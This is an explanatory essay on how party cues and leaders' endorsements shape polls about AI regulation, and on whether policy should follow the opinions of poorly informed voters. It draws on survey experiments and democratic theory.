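Ruth could change her answer on the testing bill without learning anything about AI, just because a politician she trusts came out for or against it. Such cue-taking can be a sensible use of her time, since she has a sick father to visit and will never read the bill. If she has agreed with her senator about hospitals and taxes for twenty years, the senator's vote is a fair forecast of what she would decide if she read it. Suppose the senator has an 80% chance of taking the side Ruth would take if she were fully informed, and her own guess from the bill's title has a 60% chance; she then does better by following the senator.

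The forecast becomes less reliable if the senator raises money from AI companies, or if AI divides people differently than hospitals and taxes do. Cue-taking also affects how to interpret a poll result. If support rests mainly on a leader's word, it may disappear when the leader changes position, and a leader who cites that support as the will of the public is partly citing their own influence.

### Adding a name to the question

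To measure cue-taking, a pollster divides the sample at random. One group reads a description of the testing bill, and the other reads the same description plus the sentence "President Trump supports this bill." Any difference beyond sampling error must come from that sentence. The pollster has to calculate it separately for each party, as these invented results show:

| | Support without Trump's name | Support with it | Effect |
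|---|---|---|---|
| Republicans | 60% | 72% | +12 |
| Democrats | 70% | 62% | −8 |
| Both parties, in equal numbers | 65% | 67% | +2 |

The name turned a 10-point gap between the parties into a 10-point gap the other way, although it hardly seems to matter in the bottom row alone. The test needs a large sample because, with 250 Republicans in each group, chance alone could easily produce a difference of up to 9 points.

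In 1995, The Washington Post asked people about the Public Affairs Act, the invented law from Bishop's experiments, and told them who wanted to repeal it. Some heard that it was President Clinton, and others that it was Republicans in Congress. Democrats were more likely to agree with Clinton, and Republicans with their own party. Nobody could have known anything about the act, so the names must have made the difference. But these people weren't necessarily following their party blindly, since a Democrat who hears that Clinton wants to repeal a law can reasonably guess that it does something Democrats dislike.

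The act is an extreme case because respondents had almost no other information. *Information and Issue Constraints on Party Cues* found in a survey experiment that a policy's details influenced people more than party cues did when the policy was easy to classify as liberal or conservative. Details had the most influence relative to cues when they showed which values were at stake and whom the policy would help or hurt. A bill on testing frontier models is hard to classify from its name, so a party label could have a large effect on people who read only the name and a much smaller one on people who read a full description.

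A leader's endorsement can sway people even when a policy would clearly cost them money. Particle.news' *New Poll Shows Trump Endorsement Drives Supporters to Accept Higher Taxes* describes a randomised experiment by Politico and the pollster Public First. The median Trump supporter would accept about $65 a month more in taxes for a bill that Trump endorsed. Trump's opponents would give up about $33 a month in savings to resist a bill he endorsed.

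### AI polls that name a party or a president

Published experiments that add a party's name to an otherwise identical question about AI policy are hard to find. *How U.S. Voters Feel About AI Accelerationism* (Toscano and Stone, 2026) is the nearest. It reports a survey of almost 6,200 Americans for the Institute for Family Studies, which opposes "preemption" (using federal law to block state laws on AI). Each respondent read about one candidate for the 2026 elections. The researchers randomly varied whether the candidate was a Democrat or a Republican, and whether the candidate wanted to make AI companies liable for harm to children, limit state regulation of AI, or speed up permits for power generation for data centres. Respondents then said whether this made them more or less likely to vote for the candidate.

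Trump and Harris voters both favoured candidates who supported liability. On preemption and power generation, Republican-leaning voters were fairly neutral nationally and more negative in the six states with extra interviews. Those in Michigan and Louisiana were especially willing to turn against a candidate who supported preemption. By then Republican leaders had twice tried to get preemption through Congress, and Trump had signed an order seeking a light national framework. If Republican voters had simply followed their leaders, supporting preemption would have helped Republican candidates.

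However, many of those voters may not have known what their leaders wanted. The experiment also tested whether a candidate's position on AI changes people's view of the candidate, whereas cue-taking means adopting a position because one's party or its leaders hold it. Toscano and Stone themselves advise some skepticism about what people say about changing their vote.

The same survey could have included a better test. Respondents read statements about AI without the speakers' names. Of these voters, 44% agreed with Josh Hawley, a Republican senator, that AI works against the working man, and 35% agreed with David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, that the US should clear away red tape for AI companies. Showing the names to a random half of respondents would have revealed which message Republicans prefer when they know who is speaking.

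Other pollsters name Trump but leave out the comparison group. For its *National Tracking Poll* (2026), the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) told 750 Republican voters that Trump was considering a plan to let the government test advanced AI for national security risks before release. 77% supported the plan and 13% opposed it. Because every respondent was told about Trump, the poll can't show whether his name affected support. Leaving his name out for half of the sample would have allowed ARI to detect an effect of more than about 6 points.

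A poll from the same week suggests that party likely has some effect on people's answers. Mitchell (2026), in *Voters Overwhelmingly Support White House Draft Executive Order*, reports that 90% of Trump voters and 79% of Harris voters wanted the White House to vet AI systems for safety. In a University of Massachusetts Amherst poll a year earlier, by contrast, more Democrats (66%) than Republicans (54%) wanted strict regulation of AI, as Eichen, Theodoridis and colleagues report in *Poll finds bipartisan agreement on a key issue*. The University of Maryland's surveys also suggest an effect, since support for testing rose among Republicans and fell among Democrats between 2024 and 2025, when the presidency changed hands.

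Republicans may have taken their cue from a Republican White House, but people may also have been thinking about who would do the vetting. According to The Washington Times (2026), Pew found that 54% of Republicans and 36% of Democrats had at least some trust in the US to regulate AI. A Harris voter who wants testing but doesn't trust this administration to do it has a reason to hesitate, and only 5% of Harris voters opposed the idea.

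Some polls vary the party and the policy together, so they can't isolate the effect of the party. In the Center for American Progress's *CAP Utilites and Data Centers Polling* (2026), one proposal begins "Some Democrats are proposing" and describes a mandatory pause on new data centres, while another begins "Some Republicans are proposing" and describes AI companies voluntarily building their own power stations. If Republicans preferred the second, the reason could be the party or the voluntary approach.

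Party labels can also change how people respond to an AI system. In a preregistered experiment with 2,144 Americans, DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) had people talk with ChatGPT about a misconception they held on economic policy. ChatGPT was 28% less persuasive when a short message first warned people that it was biased against their party. The warning was a cue about whom to believe, so the experiment doesn't show whether a similar message would change anyone's view of AI regulation.

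### How AI became a party issue in the states

Voters can follow a party only after it has taken a position. Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff (2026) studied how parties came to take positions on AI in US state legislatures in *How New Issues Become Polarized*. They emailed 7,355 state legislators in December 2021 and got answers from 129 offices in 44 states. They also followed AI bills through the legislatures of Idaho, Illinois and Colorado.

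| Legislators who said that | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| AI's social and ethical risks are a major concern | 76% | 70% |
| Formal government regulation is the best approach | 67% | 38% |
| The risks of police use outweigh the benefits | 51% | 18% |
| The risks of autonomous weapons outweigh the benefits | 65% | 29% |
| The risks of self-driving vehicles outweigh the benefits | 28% | 31% |

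Only about 43 Democrats and 84 Republicans took part, so chance alone could produce a gap of around 16 points. The small gaps in the first and last rows are therefore weak evidence that the parties agreed, but the three large ones are probably real. According to Jacobson and colleagues, AI had no established party cues at the time, so legislators were presumably applying their existing views on policing, defence and the size of government.

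The bills followed a similar pattern. In 2019, supporters of an Idaho bill on software that assesses defendants before trial wanted proof that the software was free of bias. Opponents disputed that racial bias was a problem, so the supporters settled for making the software open to inspection, and the bill passed unanimously. That year, Illinois passed a law, with support from both parties, that required employers to tell job applicants when AI would review their video interviews. Two years later, a small group of Republicans voted against an amendment that made some employers report applicants' race. Colorado's 2021 law on discrimination in insurance pricing passed on a party-line vote. But the next year, some of its most vocal Republican opponents voted to restrict the use of facial recognition by police and schools.

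Jacobson and colleagues conclude that AI divides the parties when a bill connects it to an issue they already fight about. The sponsors of the testing bill could therefore affect which cues Ruth hears by presenting the bill as a defence against terrorism or as a remedy for discrimination. The study covers only bills that became law, so it may miss the cases where party conflict was strongest.

### Party gaps in views of AI companies

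Views of OpenAI have quickly divided along party lines. The Axios Harris Poll 100 ranks well-known companies by reputation. Axios reports that OpenAI scored 1 point higher among Republicans than among Democrats in 2024 and 12 points higher in 2026. Between those polls, Trump returned to the White House and embraced the AI industry. Some Republicans may have followed him, and Democrats may have reacted against him. But the gap could also have widened without anyone taking a cue from him, because young voters lean Democratic and worry more than others about their job prospects.

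Anthropic's party gap is harder to explain by cue-taking. The company's dispute with the Department of Defense angered the administration in 2026. If Republicans took their opinions of companies from Trump, they should have rated Anthropic lower, yet its party gap was 1 point. The dispute may have cancelled out a Republican lean like the one toward OpenAI. There are no earlier scores to check this against, because the ranking first included Anthropic in 2026, according to The Washington Times. Many Republicans had also never heard of the company, and those who had may not be typical.

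The evidence on AI in general is mixed. A daily tracking project, *Support for AI Development* (2024), found that Republican support for developing AI moved above Democratic support in December 2024, a month after the Republicans won the presidency and Congress. This suggests people may be more willing to support a powerful technology when their own party is in power. Yet Mahoning Matters' *Divided Americans agree on one issue — AI — for the first time* reports that in Pew surveys published in November 2025, Republicans and Democrats were equally concerned about AI in daily life. They disagreed then about whether to trust the US to regulate it.

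### President Trump's statements as a test

Trump's remarks about AI in the autumn of 2026 were a chance to observe cue-taking outside an experiment. On 14 September, the Associated Press reported that Trump had called fears of AI destroying humanity a "hoax". In early October he announced a task force on AI. A month later Reuters quoted him as saying "I don't mind guardrails", provided they did not leave the US far behind China. On 19 November, according to Bloomberg, he told foreign leaders that "we oppose any form of robust regulation".

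If Republicans followed the president, their concern should have fallen in mid-September. Other news could have changed everybody's opinion in the same weeks, so an analyst would compare them with Democrats:

effect of the remark = change among Republicans − change among Democrats

Suppose concern fell from 68% to 62% among Republicans and rose from 77% to 79% among Democrats. The estimate would be −8 points, but 2 of those points may come from Democrats who became more worried because Trump had told people not to be. The later statements would help confirm the result. If Republican concern fell after "hoax" and recovered after "I don't mind guardrails", it would be hard to attribute both changes to other news.

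Polls that asked both parties the same question before and after these remarks are hard to find. In May, 77% of Democrats and 68% of Republicans said that AI was developing too fast, a gap of 9 points, according to YouGov's *Most Americans say artificial intelligence (AI) development moving too fast* (2026). YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) found that, days after the "hoax" remark, 53% of Democrats and 29% of Republicans called the risks of AI "very serious", a gap of 24 points. The larger gap doesn't show that Trump's remark widened the divide, because the questions were different. Someone can think AI is moving too fast and call its risks only somewhat serious, so the second question might have produced a 24-point gap in May too.

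In October, a poll by the Associated Press and the research centre NORC asked about speed again. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Bull, 2026) reports that 64% overall held that view. In an Associated Press article with the same title, Ortutay and Sanders report that worries about AI crossed party lines. YouGov's overall figure in May was 71%, but the two pollsters recruited their respondents differently, so the 7-point difference can't be attributed to Trump.

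*Trump and AI* (2026) reports what may be the most useful poll. On 15 and 16 September, starting the day after the remark, pollsters asked 1,007 likely voters what they prioritised on AI and what they thought Trump prioritised.

| | Democrats | Republicans | Independents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prioritise safety themselves | 80% | 73% | 77% |
| Prioritise innovation themselves | 10% | 18% | 10% |
| Think Trump prioritises innovation | 63% | 42% | 60% |
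| Think Trump prioritises safety | 3% | 28% | 9% |
| Not sure what Trump prioritises | 34% | 30% | 32% |

Since 73% of Republicans put safety first and 42% thought Trump put innovation first, at least 15% must have given both answers. So at least a third of the Republicans who thought Trump put innovation first (15 of the 42) disagreed with what they believed was his position. The 28% who thought Trump put safety first are harder to interpret, because people who want safety may assume that a president they like wants it too.

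One or two days may have been too short for the remark to reach people, let alone persuade them. Still, other polls that autumn give little sign that Republicans came to agree with it. *Trump's AI Force, and the hoax claim that fails* (Stan, 2026) cites polling from that week in which 47% of Republicans opposed data centres. Quinnipiac University Poll's *Generic Ballot For Control Of U.S. House* (2026) found at the end of the month that 71% of respondents preferred candidates who supported stricter guardrails on AI. Neither figure has a comparable one from before the remark, so a modest effect could have gone unnoticed.

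### Why the cues may be weak

A cue can change people's answers only if it reaches them. In the *Trump and AI* poll, every Republican either approved or disapproved of Trump's overall job performance, but 42% were not sure about his handling of AI policy.

People are equally vague about the parties. Navigator Research's *Views of AI and Data Centers* found that 23% trusted Democrats more on AI and 25% trusted Republicans more, and most trusted neither or didn't know. Polls that push people to choose give inconsistent results. Fox News' *Meta's $600B AI investment could reshape jobs and America's workforce* (2026) reports that voters chose the Democrats by 51% to 46% in April. Rothschild's *Voters give edge to GOP over Dems on AI* (2026) reports that a New York Times/Siena poll in September gave Republicans a small edge. A week later, Rasmussen Reports' *Artificial Intelligence Issue Favors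 Democrats* gave Democrats a significant advantage. Voters with a settled idea of what each party stood for on AI would probably not have produced such different results within a week.

Republican politicians also disagree among themselves about AI. In September, more than a dozen Republican members of Congress said they took the risks of AI seriously, according to Raw Story's *Republican makes 'unusually broad break with Trump' on doomsday risk* (2026). Earlier, 17 Republican governors had opposed a federal moratorium on state AI laws. A Republican voter could therefore follow Republican politicians on either side. But NOTUS's *I Tried to Document How Every Member of Congress Feels About AI* found that views in Congress now largely follow party lines, with Democrats wanting more guardrails and most Republicans preferring a hands-off approach. If that continues, voters will recognise their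 party's cues more easily.

For the same reason, an experiment can exaggerate how much cues matter in daily life, because everyone in one group gets the message. If a cue moves Republicans by 12 points when all of them read it, but only a quarter come across it in the news, it will move Republicans as a whole by about 3 points. Skytte (2025), in *The Effect of Real-news Party Cues*, found that party cues in real news reports barely changed most people's views on policy.

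An experiment can also make the effect look too small. Republicans who have already heard Trump's position and adopted it will give the same answer in both groups. If every Republican had done so, the experiment would show no effect, even though all of them had followed the president. A pollster should ask a separate group where Trump stands on the bill, to learn how many people already know his position.

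### Following a leader or sharing their values

Even a large gap between the parties may arise without people taking their answers from their party. *New research warns of a looming partisan battle over artificial intelligence* (Dolan, 2026) describes a survey by Borwein and colleagues of about 6,000 Americans and Canadians. The researchers sorted people into four groups by whom they expected AI to help and harm. People who saw AI as a threat tended to want restrictions that would protect jobs, while optimists preferred help for workers to adapt, such as retraining. These beliefs lined up with people's existing politics. Someone who has always distrusted big employers could reach the same position on AI as a Democratic senator without ever hearing the senator speak.

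In the Massachusetts poll, the party difference on strict regulation disappeared once the researchers adjusted for respondents' other characteristics. This fits the idea that Democrats and Republicans disagree because they differ in other ways. It doesn't rule out cue-taking, since people can also take cues from outside the parties, such as from religious leaders or commentators.

The timing of people's answers is better evidence of whether they follow their party. If Ruth supported testing in the spring and her senator endorsed it in the summer, she can't have been following the senator. If she switched to support a week after the endorsement, she may have been. Freeder and colleagues found that people who knew their party's position and disagreed with it tended to have unstable views. This is suggestive, but a panel on AI would have to interview people before the leader spoke.

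Researchers can also study values without mentioning a party. *Artificial Intelligence and Political Polarization*, an experiment scheduled to run from August to November 2026, prompts people to think about different parts of their identity, including their economic position. Participants then divide $100 among four organisations that deal with different consequences of AI. If thinking about their economic position changes how they divide the money, their opinions on AI depend partly on which of their own concerns they have in mind, even when no leader is involved.

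The clearest test is to give people opposite cues from the same leader. Pollsters usually have to invent one of the positions, but Trump supplied both. A pollster could show a third of Republicans the remark about not minding guardrails, a third the remark about opposing robust regulation, and the rest neither, and then ask everyone about the testing bill. These are invented results for two kinds of public:

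| Republican support for the bill | No remark | "I don't mind guardrails" | "we oppose any form of robust regulation" |
|---|---|---|---|
| If many follow Trump | 60% | 72% | 48% |
| If they only share his values | 60% | 60% | 60% |

In the first row, at least 24% of Republicans would have given a different answer depending on which remark they read. Some of them might have used the remark to infer what the bill does, as people could with the Public Affairs Act. To find out, the pollster could repeat the experiment with a full description of who would run the tests, what they would look for and what would happen to a model that failed. People who had used Trump's remark only to fill in those details would no longer need it, so a gap that stayed near 24 points would mean that Republicans were following him.

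## Should policy follow the opinions of people who know little?

Suppose Ruth passes every check so far. She is a genuine respondent, she read the question, she gives the same answer six months later, and she didn't copy it from her senator. She still doesn't know how a chatbot works or what the testing bill requires. No survey method can settle whether a legislator should give her answer any weight, because that depends on what public opinion is for. Philosophers and political scientists debated this long before anyone polled the public on AI.

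### Reasons to discount what people say

In *The Classical Doctrine of Democracy*, a chapter of a 1942 book, the economist Joseph Schumpeter argued that ordinary people reason well about things they deal with daily, because they suffer for their mistakes. Someone who buys bad shoes learns to buy better ones. But on national affairs citizens belong to "the committee of the whole nation", which is too big to work, so they put less disciplined effort into a political problem than into a game of bridge. Schumpeter thought more information would not help much, since a lawyer who reads a brief critically will still read political news carelessly. He found this kind of ignorance more shocking among educated people than among the uneducated.

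Extinction from AI fits this description well, since nobody can learn about it from experience. Job losses fit it less well. Schumpeter accepted that people form definite wishes about national issues that affect their own income, although he thought those wishes were often short-sighted. By his standard, Ruth's view on AI and her brother's job deserves more attention than her view on the testing bill.

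Schumpeter also warned that when people have no definite wishes, organised groups can create them, much as advertisers do. Advertising can't sell a bad cigarette forever, because smokers try it, but the public can seldom try out a policy. Schumpeter concluded that voters should choose between competing leaders, who should then decide the issues. A legislator who agreed would treat 86% support for safety standards as a forecast of how voters might react, and would not feel bound by it.

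Brennan (2011), in *The Right to a Competent Electorate*, wants to take the vote away from people who know too little. If a jury ignored the whole trial and then convicted the defendant, Brennan thinks the state would be wrong to enforce the verdict even if the defendant were guilty. From such cases he derives a "competence principle" that it is unjust to take away people's life, liberty or property by force, or to significantly alter their prospects by force, on the basis of an incompetent or morally unreasonable decision. Governments make such decisions all the time, and voters choose the governments, so Brennan would let only citizens who can demonstrate competence vote. He concedes that this might also be unjust, because reasonable people could object to any way of deciding who is competent, but he thinks it would be less unjust than letting everyone vote.

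The principle doesn't apply directly to a poll, because respondents can't enforce anything. It does apply if a legislator votes for the testing bill only because 86% of respondents liked the idea, since the law would then rest on the respondents' reasoning. It doesn't apply to a legislator who has studied the bill and is also pleased that it is popular.

*Democratic Legitimacy and the Competence Obligation* replies that political parties can make competence easy to achieve. If every party on the ballot has a sound programme, voters need to know very little to choose an acceptable one. The comparison with juries also has a weakness, because a court can easily replace a bad juror, but a test for voters would exclude a large part of the population. That group would probably include many poor people, whose interests politicians could then neglect. A general test also wouldn't select people who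 understand AI, since many of those who passed would know as little about frontier labs as Ruth does.

Bishop, the political scientist who asked people about the invented Public Affairs Act, argues in *The Illusion of Public Opinion* that much of what the media report as public opinion is an illusion. He says pollsters create it by putting vague or misleading questions to people who make up their answers on the spot. Berinsky (2005), in a review of the book, calls the argument provocative but says even the staunchest defenders of polls have to take the evidence seriously. The polls on SB 1047 fit Bishop's criticism, since support ranged from 28% to 62% depending on how the bill was described.

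Pollsters can also mislead with a true statement. *Three Schools of Thought on "Public Opinion" Measures* (Moore, 2011) describes polls about whether Frank Lautenberg, a senator from New Jersey, was too old to run again in 2008. A majority said yes when pollsters told them he was 84, but a majority said no when pollsters didn't mention his age. Moore calls the first result "hypothetical opinion", because it shows what voters might think if they all knew the senator's age. A poll that describes an AI bill before asking about it also measures hypothetical opinion. The result is useful to a legislator who wants to know how voters would respond to a campaign about the bill, but it is wrong to report it as what the public already thinks.

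Even Bishop seems to think that pollsters can measure something. Moore objected that an article by Bishop and Stephen Mockabee implied that nobody could meaningfully measure opinion over time. Bishop and Mockabee then added a section recommending experiments and follow-up probes to find out how people understand a question.

### An equal say in a shared danger

Defenders of an equal say argue that Ruth's opinion should count as much as an engineer's, even though she knows less, because she has as much to lose if AI could kill everyone. A surgeon knows far more than a patient but still needs the patient's consent, and the patient may refuse even for a poor reason. On this view, people have no right to risk Ruth's life by building a dangerous system without asking her.

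Brennan answers that a vote gives people a say over others as well as over themselves, and that nobody has a basic right to run other people's lives. A patient who refuses surgery affects mainly herself, but if Ruth helps block a new AI model, she may delay a drug that somebody else's father needs.

But the same reply counts against the companies. Brennan defends the competence principle partly by arguing that it is unjust to expose people to undue risk, and a frontier lab that trains a dangerous model exposes everyone to a risk they didn't choose. The lab's engineers are technically competent, unlike Brennan's bad juries, but courts also remove jurors for bias, and they would remove one who stood to make billions from an acquittal. So even if ignorant voters shouldn't decide how much risk to take with AI, it doesn't follow that the labs should.

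Giving everyone an equal say also leaves open how to count the votes. Page and Shapiro (1988), in *Democracy, Information, and the Rational Public*, favour majority rule and cite a 1952 proof by Kenneth May. May showed that, for a choice between two options, simple majority rule is the only method that always produces a winner or a tie, counts everybody equally, favours neither option, and never lets extra support hurt an option. Favouring neither option is questionable when only one of them is reversible. A country that regrets banning a model can lift the ban, but nobody can undo an extinction. Someone could therefore believe in equal votes and still want a two-thirds majority before a company may take a grave risk.

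### Can a crowd know more than its members?

Page and Shapiro argue that the public as a whole is less ignorant than its members. They collected 1,128 policy questions that American pollsters had asked more than once between 1935 and the late 1980s. On 58% of them, the overall result never moved by as much as 6 percentage points. Opinion swung back and forth on only 31 of the 173 questions asked often enough to test for this. When opinion did change, it was usually for an understandable reason. In recessions, for example, fewer Americans wanted to spend money on the space programme.

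Page and Shapiro argue that totals stay steady while individuals' answers change because errors and passing moods cancel out across people. For example, one person misreads a question in one direction and another misreads it in the other. A habit of agreeing with everything would also produce steady totals, but Page and Shapiro note that the size and direction of majorities vary from question to question in ways that fit a coherent set of values, which such a habit wouldn't produce.

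They also appeal to a theorem by the Marquis de Condorcet, an 18th-century French mathematician. It applies to questions that have a right answer, such as whether the testing bill would make a catastrophe less likely. Suppose that each person has a 55% chance of being right and that everyone judges independently. With three people, the majority is right if all three are right or exactly two are:

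0.55³ + 3 × 0.55² × 0.45 = 0.575

The advantage grows as more people vote. If each person is slightly more likely to be wrong than right, the majority gets worse instead.

| Number of voters | Majority is right if each person is right 55% of the time | Majority is right if each person is right 45% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55% | 45% |
| 3 | 57% | 43% |
| 101 | 84% | 16% |
| 1,001 | 99.9% | 0.1% |

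What the right-hand column shows could happen with AI. In the August 2025 survey about chatbots, more people thought that a chatbot looks up its answers in a database than chose the correct description. If the public had voted on how chatbots work, the wrong answer would have won, and a larger electorate would have made that result more certain.

The theorem can also fail when people are right more often than not. Hawthorne, who defends voting as a way to find the better policy, requires people to vote on their own best judgment and not with a bloc. Suppose that 201 of the 1,001 voters repeat whatever a well-known commentator says, and that the commentator, like everyone else, is right 55% of the time. About 440 of the other 800 will vote correctly, which is less than a majority of the 1,001, so the crowd is right only when the commentator is right and the 201 followers raise the total to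 about 641. Each voter is as reliable as before, but the crowd is now right only 55% of the time, the same as one person.

Landemore argues in *Democratic Reason* that a group's intelligence depends on both how able its members are and how differently they think, and that research on public opinion has mostly ignored these differences. This is a good reason not to judge a collective decision by quiz scores alone. But thinking differently helps only if it leads people to make different errors. A nurse and a truck driver may notice different dangers in AI and still both wrongly believe that programmers write a chatbot's rules by hand.

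Defenders of shortcuts don't think people need to work out the answer for themselves. The political scientist Arthur Lupia studied Los Angeles County voters who faced five rival ballot measures on insurance in 1988. Those who knew little about the measures but knew the insurance industry's position voted much like well-informed people. Ruth might do equally well on the testing bill if she knew which AI companies opposed it. But the companies' motives would be harder to judge than the insurers', because a lab could support a bill to protect the public or to burden smaller rivals.

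Shortcuts can reduce the benefit of aggregation. In the earlier example, Ruth raised her chance of choosing correctly from 60% to 80% by following her senator. If 1,001 people each made an independent guess that was right 60% of the time, the majority would almost never be wrong. If they all followed the same senator, each person would be right more often, but the majority would be right only 80% of the time. The public gains most from shortcuts when people trust different sources that make different mistakes.

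Page and Shapiro accept that people use shortcuts, but they worry about who supplies them. In their research, experts and commentators in the news were associated with especially large changes in opinion. They also describe American officials misleading the public, above all on foreign affairs. If the public reaches a foolish conclusion after hearing false information, Page and Shapiro blame the people who supplied the information.

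Fishkin would give most weight to the opinions people hold after a deliberative poll. This partly answers Schumpeter, because someone in a small group that meets to discuss one issue has more reason to concentrate than one voter among millions. But most voters do not take part, so a legislator who follows the deliberators over an ordinary poll overrules the opinions voters hold in favour of opinions they might have held if they had deliberated. These are again hypothetical opinions, although they rest on far more than one fact about a senator's age.

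### The public sets the aims and specialists choose the means

Many people on different sides of this argument could accept a division of labour in which the public decides what AI policy should achieve and how much risk is acceptable, and specialists decide how to achieve it. Ruth can say how much danger she would accept in return for better medicine without understanding how a company trains an AI model. That question has no correct answer for a majority to find, so Condorcet's theorem doesn't help with it, but the case for an equal say applies in full. Schumpeter would still doubt that Ruth has definite aims.

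In the October 2025 survey by Eom and colleagues, Americans on average wanted 57% of future debate about AI policy to focus on science and 42% on the public's values. More disagreed (39%) than agreed (24%) that creating AI is a matter of right and wrong.

Some polls already ask about aims. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that eight in ten Americans thought the government should prioritise protecting workers and keeping AI under human control. Respondents can answer such a question without knowing any bill, but they can also endorse every aim on a list without having to give anything up. To learn how much risk people accept, a pollster has to ask what they would give up, for example how many years they would wait for new medicines if waiting cut the chance of a catastrophe from 2% to 1%. Many people would struggle to answer that consistently because they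 use percentages loosely.

Most policy questions mix aims and means:

| Question | What the public could decide | What specialists would have to find out |
|---|---|---|
| How much risk of catastrophe is acceptable? | How to weigh the benefits of AI against the lives of people now and in future | How large the risk and the benefits are |
| Which training runs should be licensed? | Whether it is worse to block a safe model or to approve a dangerous one | Which models could do great damage, and how reliably tests detect them |
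| Who should test the models? | Whom to trust, and who should answer for mistakes | Who has the necessary skill and equipment |

The question about licences is mostly technical, but even there specialists can't avoid a judgment about values. Suppose companies propose 1,000 training runs, of which 10 would produce a dangerous model. A lenient test would stop 8 dangerous runs and 50 safe ones. A strict test would stop 9 dangerous runs and 300 safe ones. Specialists can estimate these numbers, but they have no special expertise in deciding whether stopping one more dangerous model is worth losing 250 more safe ones. If the regulator simply picks a test, it makes that judgment for everybody.

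People's aims depend on facts, too. Ruth might accept a 1% risk because she believes AI will soon cure her father. If she learned the cure was thirty years away, she might accept much less. The specialists who tell her what to expect from AI therefore influence the aim they are supposed to serve.

Disagreement among experts makes the division harder. Suppose the public will accept a project with up to a 1% chance of catastrophe. Of ten specialists, nine put the chance at 0.5% and one puts it at 20%. The project may go ahead if policy follows their median estimate, 0.5%, but must stop if it follows their mean, 2.45%. The seemingly technical choice between median and mean decides how much a minority's alarm should count. The 2023 survey of AI researchers had a similar gap between median and mean.

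Disagreement among experts doesn't make Ruth better at judging whether 0.5% or 20% is closer to the truth. But she can reasonably say how cautious the government should be while the experts disagree, and whether a company should have to prove its model safe or the government should have to prove it dangerous. Even then, someone has to decide who counts as an expert. Page and Shapiro ask who trains, funds and selects the experts whom the public hears. The question is awkward for AI because some of the people who know most about the newest models work for the companies that sell them.

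### Polls as a mandate in 2025 and 2026

Researchers who want policymakers to take the public seriously on AI usually make a fairly modest case. In their review for Brookings, Dreksler and colleagues call inattention to the public's views a democratic blind spot and perhaps a strategic error. They argue that technologists and policymakers need to understand the people their decisions will affect, whatever their goals, and that rules that ignore those people risk losing legitimacy and effectiveness. In a longer overview for the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research organisation, Dreksler and colleagues give three uses for research on public opinion: it helps to explain how people behave, can track effects of AI that are hard to measure otherwise, and gives those affected a voice. They add that surveys are a limited way for people to take part in decisions. Brennan could accept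 the first two uses, because a government can learn from public opinion without following it.

Campaigners often claim more than polls show. Gold (2026), in *The public wants a say in AI development*, reports on a September poll for a new organisation launched by Alex Bores, a New York politician who lost a race for Congress in which the AI industry opposed him. Democratic and Republican voters agreed that the American public, not Silicon Valley billionaires, should decide the future of AI. This is good evidence that people want to be consulted, but it doesn't show what they would decide. A majority in a poll doesn't give anyone authority either. Ginsberg, in *The Perils of Polling*, points out that the US Constitution doesn't require officials to follow polls, and that George W. Bush kept American forces in Iraq while his own ratings fell.

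Published arguments that dismiss AI polls only because respondents are ignorant are hard to find. The argument that voters don't care enough about AI for their views to drive policy is easier to find. In the poll for Bores's organisation, the 1,502 registered voters ranked AI last of 13 issues. In June 2025, Trippenbach and colleagues surveyed about 2,000 people in each of five countries and found that they ranked the use of AI below war, climate change, mental health and unemployment. They argue that when the public gives an issue low priority, elites and institutions determine the policy, and that in the United States this favours the technology lobby.

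A legislator can have a reason to side with a small minority if its members are much more likely to switch their votes over the issue. Suppose that 80% of voters support a licensing law and 10% oppose it. If 1 in 100 supporters and 1 in 10 opponents would switch their vote over the issue, a legislator who votes for the law gains 0.8% of the electorate and loses 1%. This explains why politicians might ignore a large majority, but it doesn't show that they should. Some people defend such outcomes by arguing that the opponents care more. The usual evidence for that is political activity and money, which Page and Shapiro reject because people differ greatly in how much of either they can contribute.

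Page and Shapiro also found that when American policy changed, it moved in the opposite direction to public opinion about a third of the time. So opinion may well influence policy, but majority support in a poll doesn't guarantee that a law will pass.

A low ranking for AI doesn't prove that people are indifferent to it. Someone who fears losing a job to AI may put the economy first and AI last. The ranking can also change. In late October 2026, Mousicos suggested that superintelligent AI could affect how Americans voted in the midterm elections, but the poll behind the headline showed that most voters opposed building it, which doesn't mean the issue would decide their vote.

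Trippenbach and colleagues want campaigners to raise the priority of AI by talking about jobs and children instead of extinction. They hope this will create demand for laws that reduce AI's risks more broadly. This fits Schumpeter's account of how groups, including idealists, manufacture the public's will. Campaigners could fairly reply that companies lobby too, and that if the public stays silent, the lobbyists will decide. Still, if Ruth writes to her senator because she is afraid of what chatbots do to children, the senator can't honestly cite her letter as support for licensing training runs, even if one law could deal with both.
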